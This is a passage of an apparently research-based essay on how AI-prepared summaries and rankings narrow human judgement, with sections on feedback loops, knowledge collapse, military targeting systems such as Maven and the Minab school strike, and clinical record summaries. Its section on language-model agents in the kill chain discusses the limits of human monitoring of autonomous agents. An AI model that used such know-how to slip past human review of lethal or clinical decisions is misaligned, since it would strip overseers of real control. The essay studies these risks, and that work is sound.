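Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced part of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They showed a slight bias, answering "more sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with that algorithm, their rate of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. Interaction between people didn't amplify the bias in this way. People who worked with an accurate algorithm, by contrast, became more accurate.

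In these experiments, bias passed from people to an algorithm and then to other people within short sessions. This shows that each step can happen, but not that the bias would keep growing over months of retraining. The faces were also deliberately ambiguous, and participants had no other evidence.

Kallel and El Louadi cite research in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost rare cases. They treat this only as an analogy for what might happen to human knowledge, but it applies more directly to the officer's software. A column carrying families is a rare case, and if summaries leave the families out, later models retrained on those summaries will have fewer such cases to learn from.

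Ordinary user ratings create a similar risk. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than of conversations in general. They also tested a model that scores answers during training. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had built it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers who train on short-term approval could therefore unintentionally strengthen disempowering behaviour.

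Slower retraining may help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) models an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. When the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve what people learn across a wide range of conditions, but none do when it updates too fast. Engineers can also train on what actually happened, such as who turned out to be in the vehicles, rather than on approvals. That is easy for a weather forecast but difficult for an air strike, since nobody learns what would have happened if the officer had blocked the bridge.

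### Similar models and fewer disagreements

Suppose ten headquarters each have an analyst who overlooks an unusual sighting 27% of the time. If the analysts err independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about two in a million. If all ten headquarters instead use the same model, which also has a 27% miss rate and misses the same sightings everywhere, the chance is 27%. When the model overlooks the sighting, each officer may trust the list it gave her more because the other nine officers agree with her, and this added trust then leads to wider adoption of the model.

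Different models can give very similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and found strong similarities among one model's repeated answers and across different models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers described it as a river or a weaver. Writing metaphors differs greatly from generating tactical options, but both tasks have many acceptable answers and benefit from a wide range of suggestions. The study compares models at one point in time, so it doesn't show that their users have become more alike.

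The longest record comes from science, where *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Each scientist has a reason to adopt AI even if all of them would prefer a wider field, because the rewards go to the individual while the narrowing affects everyone.

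More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the difference in output. Much of the record also predates chatbots, and "AI" in these papers often means machine learning for analysing data. Such tools work best where data are plentiful, which may draw researchers to established topics even if they hand over no judgement. The results are good evidence that narrowing accompanies AI use, but weaker evidence that offloading causes it.

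Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones trained on nearby or specialised data. In their model, local systems reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. An army could apply this by giving some headquarters different software, or none. Some of those headquarters might then get a weaker tool, and the army would gain little if the products shared the same blind spots.

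### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how individually sensible choices could deplete a community's knowledge. In the model, good decisions need both shared general knowledge, such as how armed groups in the region usually move, and context-specific knowledge, such as who is travelling in tonight's column. An officer who studies a case herself learns about that case and also adds a little to the general knowledge, perhaps by writing up a new tactic. She gains almost nothing personally from that addition, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

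Her payoff is

*G*(*X*) × Δ<sub>G</sub> + *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) × Δ<sub>X</sub> − *e*<sup>α</sup> ÷ α.

*X* is the precision of general knowledge, *Y* the precision of a person's knowledge of the case, and *e* her effort. *G* converts precision into the chance of judging correctly, and α sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. General knowledge is worth Δ<sub>G</sub> alone, and having both kinds is worth a further Δ<sub>X</sub>. Knowledge of the case is worth nothing by itself, because someone without general knowledge couldn't interpret it. The AI raises *Y* directly, so her own effort adds less and she puts in less.

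General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1 ÷ *X*<sub>next</sub> = 1 ÷ (*X* + λ × *I* × *e*) + Σ².

Here *I* is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly old knowledge goes out of date. When people put in less effort, the stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less worthwhile, so they put in even less.

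Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which the model measures as ε = 1 ÷ (α − 1). An ε of 4 means that people cut their effort by about 4% when the return to it falls by 1%. If ε is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not cause collapse. If ε is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, while one that starts with enough keeps a large stock. Once AI accuracy passes a threshold, every community loses all of its general knowledge, however much it starts with. Below that threshold, welfare typically rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate.

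The best level of AI precision is below the collapse threshold, as Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise, but it may not be far below. When very many people share knowledge, the best level approaches 1 ÷ α of the threshold. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so in that case the best level is more than 80% of the threshold. A regulator would therefore need to know the threshold fairly precisely. The MIT Stone Center describes the policy that follows from the model as a moratorium on such AI until public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better sharing of human knowledge avoids this problem, since in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

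Nobody has shown that effort responds strongly enough to cause collapse. Kallel and El Louadi call this the pivotal unknown and note that the paper doesn't estimate it. The best real-world sign of the mechanism comes from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out in public, or they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. The mechanism fails if people use the effort they save to solve harder problems and publish the answers.

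The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that it has helped design new proteins. In an extension, AI produces some general knowledge without human effort. Collapse can still happen if this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human work, but some general knowledge then survives.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model replaces one identical cohort with another, with no overlap between generations, and argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the results about stability. This would probably help, but only if the older people still have someone to teach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a separate model by Ide in which companies automate entry-level work, so novices miss the tacit knowledge they would have picked up from experts.

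### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to all of society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their own institutions, even if no AI tries to seize power.

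Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also react against new technology by forming movements, demanding laws and refusing to use products, and they may do so merely because they expect a change. Jedlička therefore thinks a steady slide is unlikely and that conflict, reversals and sudden breaks are more plausible.

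The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that the economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another and wear down resistance. Jedlička is right that they give resistance too little weight, but offers no estimate of how strong it would be. Resistance is also likely to be weakest where the change is hardest to see. Workers notice when a company replaces them and can strike, but an officer whose lists have slowly stopped mentioning civilians sees no clear change to object to.

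## Military targeting

The officer and her list are invented, but American forces do use software that turns intelligence into ranked targets. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it heavily in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US missiles hit a primary school in Minab that day, and accounts of Maven's part in the strike still conflict.

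### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. It can suggest what to attack, help staff decide what to hit first, and work out the fuel and munitions for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software therefore does much of the work of gathering and analysing data and selecting targets, while people approve the strike.

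How much the AI contributes depends on the target. According to Albergotti, it has mainly been used so far to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from lists the US has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. People look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare new satellite images with old ones.

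Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical example of how a more advanced system might handle a moving target. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and AI agents return a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians. One analyst picks a target and gets several ways to strike it. When the target prepares to leave, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The system suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They see that trade-off clearly, but the analyst's decision to consider only forces already in position has ruled out waiting for a smaller weapon.

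Anthropic's language model Claude is part of Maven, but published accounts differ on what it does there. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. A New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

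The third account is hard to reconcile with the second. They may differ partly in wording, since some reporters might call a point of interest a suggested target once Maven lists it for attack. In all the accounts, Claude helps process intelligence, but none shows that it chose a particular target. Even so, a summary that omitted a mention of a school could affect the decision to strike.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

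Public figures for the campaign are rough. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The Decoder's figure of 1,000 refers to suggested targets, and US forces may have struck a different number. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The figures don't show how many people checked the targets or how long the checks took.

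A simple calculation shows why staffing matters. If 20 reviewers each work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets, the time available for each target is

(20 × 12 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the number of reviewers and the length of their shift are invented. If two people must check every target independently, each has 7.2 minutes per target. If a proper check takes one reviewer two hours, the time the officer would need to read her patrol reports, the team can check 120 targets and must approve or drop the other 880 without a proper check.

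The reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each of 900 targets, which would leave 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This makes sense if they can tell which 100 need the extra time. Signs would include old intelligence and a site near homes or schools. Staff can also check fixed targets in the weeks before a war, so a list of 1,000 on the first day doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Time pressure is greater for targets that appear after the fighting starts.

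### The school in Minab

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, on land that used to belong to the compound. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall appeared between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reports that the separate entrances date from between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website.

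US military records still described the site as an IRGC facility. An intelligence analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises.

Two cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

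In March, officials blamed the mistake on people. The New York Times article in the Oman Observer says that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused it, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources said that human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

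Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven took in the outdated label and recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists short timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures that Bloomberg's sources described.

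The two sets of reports are compatible. People let the record go out of date, so the loss of information began before any software ranked the site. Maven then turned the outdated entry into a recommendation, and staff gave the recommendation more weight than the entry deserved. The AI-enabled system in use didn't prevent the mistake, though Albergotti may be right that AI could have found the school if someone had set it to search public sources or compare images.

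Some of the missing doubts may have appeared on screen. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If so, a fuller summary might not have saved the school, because someone still needed the time and a reason to act on the warning.

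Nobody has shown publicly what would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same wrong label, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. But a slower process might have left the site until later in the war, when someone could have followed up the alerts. Both explanations rest largely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October. That day the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would show only that a person had formal control over the decision.

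Whoever plans an attack is legally required to verify the target, whether the first mistake was an analyst's or a program's. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could help if it uses recent images and public websites, but it would add little if it checks a recommendation against the database that produced it.

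### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has led to a similar dispute. The Israeli military has used two decision-support systems there, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said people had only seconds, most famously 20, to approve a strike after Lavender suggested a target. At that speed, one reviewer could approve 2,160 targets in a 12-hour shift.

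Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they write that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this claim in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure but doesn't disprove it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander might set a low confidence threshold and reviewers might then rush through the long list it produced.

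The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many people are listed by mistake. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system gives 1,000 people scores above 0.9, with an average of 0.95, and the scores are accurate. About 50 of those people are not combatants. If a commander lowers the threshold to 0.7, this might add 2,000 people with an average score of 0.8, about 400 of whom would not be combatants. The number of mistaken entries would rise from about 50 to 450 before anyone reviewed the list.

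If Kahn and colleagues are right, the responsibility lies more with commanders and less with distracted reviewers. In that case, a person did use judgement in setting the threshold, but made a single decision for thousands of cases. Reviewers must still work with that threshold, and they can correct its mistakes only if they have enough time and evidence for each name.

### Whether civilian deaths rose because of AI

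In November 2026, the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published an analysis of Maven's early years, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi (2026) claims that civilian deaths rose when the military began using AI, and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The article describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the surveillance had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

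Maven widened the commander's decision space that night by detecting a vehicle he might not otherwise have known about. But the detection didn't show who was in the vehicle, which was the fact that mattered most. Similarly, the officer's list shows her a column but not the families.

A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction doesn't establish that Maven caused it. Total deaths depend on two things:

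civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike.

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.10 civilians each, for a total of 100. It then adopts AI and carries out 3,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.05 civilians each. The total rises to 150 even though the average per strike has halved. The AI might share responsibility for the extra 50 deaths if it made the extra strikes possible, but not if the army would have carried out those strikes anyway.

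Armies may also adopt new tools just as the fighting intensifies, moves into cities or comes under looser rules of engagement. Better recording can raise the number of known deaths too. Shabibi reports that the military fielded many of these systems years earlier than previously known, which makes it harder to separate deaths before their adoption from deaths after it. A stronger test would compare similar strikes made with and without the software in the same period.

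Similarly, if the system's defenders say that Maven protects civilians, a fall in deaths per strike would not prove it, since commanders might have moved on to easier targets.

### The military case

The first argument for these systems is speed. An enemy launcher may move within minutes, and a commander who waits for a complete file may lose the chance to stop an attack. Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, defends the use of AI on these grounds.

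The systems also save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They also report that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staff reduction is also roughly a factor of 100, so both figures may describe the same saving.

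Maven's accuracy is harder to judge. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system has changed a good deal since then. Even a less accurate system can find more objects if it examines more images. At those rates, analysts who have time for only a tenth of the images will find about 8% of the objects, while software that examines every image will find about 60%. The software will also raise more false alarms, which someone has to check.

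People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. More trust in the software might have saved the airliner. Since less trust might have saved the school in Minab, an army needs people who can tell when to trust the software.

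### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers can do this. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in an experiment that the researchers had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 adults from the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

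| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two different pairs of switching rates, but in both, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

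The last two rows differ because they are calculated differently. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of 516 and 1,592 rounds, roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The last row is the better guide to what happens when a system makes a mistake, because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

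Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer. Participants who rightly kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

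Another problem is that the civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The cadets could usually do the task. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of ability.

The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference. The two surveys took place three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared between them. The cadets were more often male (72% against 43%), knew more about AI, and came from one country. They had also volunteered for the study, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training had an effect, and call for tests with serving officers and other ranks.

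The cadets' task also differs from the officer's. In the easier rounds, a cadet could see all the features needed to check the AI's answer, but the officer can't compare her list with reports she hasn't seen. The experiment measured how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed something because the system never mentioned it. Its encouraging evidence is therefore limited to the first kind of automation bias.

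### Agents that merge the data

Rules and training for people who approve strikes may matter less if AI agents prepare the evidence. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that, under present or foreseeable conditions, militaries can't justifiably use language-model agents to merge data or manage battles in lethal operations. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

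The argument concerns four features that make these agents useful:

- **Initiative.** If the evidence is weak, an agent can send a drone to collect more. It also decides when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation.** It can make sense of conflicting material, for instance by recognising that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph come from the same truck.
- **Pursuit of goals.** It breaks a commander's instruction into smaller tasks and changes their order as events unfold.
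- **Memory.** It uses earlier missions to decide which sensors to trust and how much confidence is enough.

Each feature moves decisions from people to the agent. If a commander asks it to find a truck that may hold a hostage, the agent decides what counts as a sign of the hostage, where to look and when to stop. Because it has memory, the agent may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who can't easily tell whether it is using extra information or has made a mistake.

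Davidovic then proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must form a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. The way data is merged and interpreted largely explains why an army hits one target and not another. If an AI agent does that work, people no longer supply the judgement that explains the strike, even if a person approves it.

One of the three objections the paper considers is that people have already used their judgement in designing and testing the agent. Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide every step, but replies that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and learns from memory moves too far from what its developers or commanders intended, so their intentions can't explain the result.

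Critics may also suggest that people monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that it makes so many decisions so quickly that the monitors would need another AI to interpret them. The monitors would then be judging whether one system had checked another properly rather than whether to strike.

One objection is that a person still makes the final choice. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor whose police officer passes on evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police officer's omission mainly explains why the suspect was wrongly charged.

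The comparison works well when the agent omits something decisive. It is weaker when the summary is accurate and the options are real, because a commander who refuses a strike as too dangerous for civilians helps explain the outcome. Commanders have also always relied on staff to filter evidence. Davidovic can answer that staff are people who use judgement and can take responsibility, but this defends human involvement somewhere in the chain rather than the commander's own control.

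The argument is also partly about the future. Its main example is an imagined version of Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril, and Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that the real Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. But the US military wants such agents. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

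Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. The paper recommends better testing, fixed limits that no language model interprets, and less reliance on human approval as the main safeguard where it can't be effective.

### What the rules cover

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to add this software to the directive, name one accountable person for each engagement, and require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. With 1,000 targets and 14.4 minutes for each, the military would have to add staff or strike fewer targets to meet a serious review requirement.

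Oversight of military AI was still limited in late 2026. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, October 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

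The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Davidovic quotes the negotiating text of 18 December 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. An earlier draft, from May 2025, also called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. Davidovic thinks the requirement for human judgment and control rules out certain agents that merge data, but the passage refers to weapons, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover software that only advises a person.

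A 2025 report by the commission of REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, covers the whole life of an AI system and warns that human judgement about the use of force may erode. A separate political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce automation bias.

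If a person selected the Minab school from Maven's recommendations and US forces fired ordinary cruise missiles at it, rules for autonomous weapons would barely apply to the strike. REAIM's guidance would cover the outdated record and the software that passed it on, but governments do not have to follow it.

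## Medical records and diagnosis

Researchers can test the effects of prepared information better in medicine than in air strikes, because they can often compare a doctor's decision with a biopsy result, an expert panel's answer or the patient's later health. Summaries and advice from software improved doctors' work in some trials, but wrong advice made their diagnoses clearly worse in others.

### From record to summary

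Lin and colleagues collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays and counted 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per stay. A language model classified nearly two-thirds of them as irrelevant to the summaries that the patients' doctors had written. A good summary therefore leaves out most of the record, and the hard part is choosing what to keep. The researcher François Grolleau says the amount of information is "just too much for any human to process" (Stanford University, 2026).

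Grolleau's team built MedAgentBrief, which drafts the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system writes a first draft from the admission notes and the latest daily note, then revises it using the other notes in date order, checks it and adds citations. The finished draft has a one-line description of the patient, a list of problems and a short narrative. The system does this every night and emails the draft to the doctor in charge.

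epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives three common reasons for gaps in these drafts. Some events happened after the overnight draft, some laboratory results were stored outside the notes, and the model failed to recognise some details as important. A more capable model could fix only the last of these, because the other information never reaches it.

Length limits can also keep information out of AI summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software. The tool could handle about 6,000 words, including the summary, and in one case only two notes fit. It used a GPT-4 model from March 2023, and current models can read far more. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, such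 as that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant.

### How one word can change a diagnosis

Goodman, Yi and Morgan raised this concern early, arguing in a January 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA* that a summary's length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024).

EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a test of ChatGPT-4 on a few anonymised records. Identical instructions and documents produced summaries that listed different conditions. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also varied depending on whether the request mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. Some of this variation is useful, since a doctor worried about a heart attack wants to see the patient's cardiac history. But if the model plays down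 information that doesn't fit her suspicion, the record will seem to confirm it.

In another case, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with chills and a cough has a 10% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. If fever is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the odds rise to 3 to 9, and the probability becomes

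3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%.

If a clinician prescribes antibiotics whenever the probability is above 20%, the invented word changes the treatment. If the probability had started at 1%, the word would have raised it only to about 3%, and the treatment would have stayed the same. These numbers are made up, but they show why the same mistake can be harmless in one patient and serious in another.

A wrong adjective in a summary can affect a patient's treatment. In one of the summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied, a heart specialist's note described a patient's aortic stenosis as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors often replace the valve in severe cases and monitor moderate ones. Because "moderate" is plausible, nothing would prompt a reader to open the specialist's note.

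*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent summary may omit an allergy, a treatment that has already failed or a relevant negative finding. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug has failed may prescribe it again.

Goodman and colleagues wanted clinical tests of summarising software before hospitals adopted it widely. They expected much of it to fall outside US medical device rules, because it produces general text instead of a specific prediction.

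### Trials in which preparation helped

*The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether doctors need more information or better-organised information. Doctors wrote summaries and care plans for three real patients with complex needs. One group had notes from a single source, another had notes from several, and a third used DigiTeam, a tool that added summaries and visual displays to the notes from several sources. The researchers scored the work of 90 doctors against criteria that experts had set in advance.

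Having more notes made almost no difference to doctors' scores (0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −2.3 to 3.3). Doctors with DigiTeam scored 6.5 points higher (3.2 to 9.8) than those who had the same range of notes without it, and took no longer. However, the trial's abstract doesn't mention AI or state who or what wrote the summaries. The result is good evidence that preparing material for doctors can improve their work, but it doesn't show that a language model would prepare it equally well.

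In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a language model that searches a patient's record and writes an answer to a question about it. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten tasks, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior doctors who didn't know which tool a person had used scored the work for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Work done with Scout was no worse on any of the three, within a margin of half a point out of ten. The researchers told participants to verify their work when using Scout, but people may check less carefully on a busy ward.

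The Stanford pilot tested MedAgentBrief on real patients for ten weeks in 2025, with 11 doctors. The system wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 57% of those discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, though two independent investigators later decided that summary posed no risk.

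These ratings are encouraging but limited. Although no severe harm was found in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The doctors commented on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, so the sample probably leaves out many of the worst. There was also no comparison group.

The doctors who rated the summaries had also treated the patients. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that doctors could identify the omissions on review, but a family doctor who reads the discharge summary a week later has no memory of the hospital stay to check it against. One common omission was uncertainty about the diagnosis, including competing explanations. If the hospital team considered three diagnoses and the summary gives only one, the next doctor starts with a smaller decision space.

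Doctors also make errors when they summarise records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. They rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases.

*Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a plan for a larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which half of 284 outpatient clinicians would get Epic's summaries for 90 days. No results had appeared by early December 2026. The trial's main measure is how demanding clinicians find their work, and the others include time, productivity and satisfaction. Good results on these measures would not show whether the summaries were complete or improved diagnoses.

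### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked patient outcomes as well as paperwork. Their 2025 trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. As an officer typed notes, GPT-4o analysed them and advised on diagnosis and treatment. The tool didn't summarise old records, so the officer had described the patient before any advice appeared.

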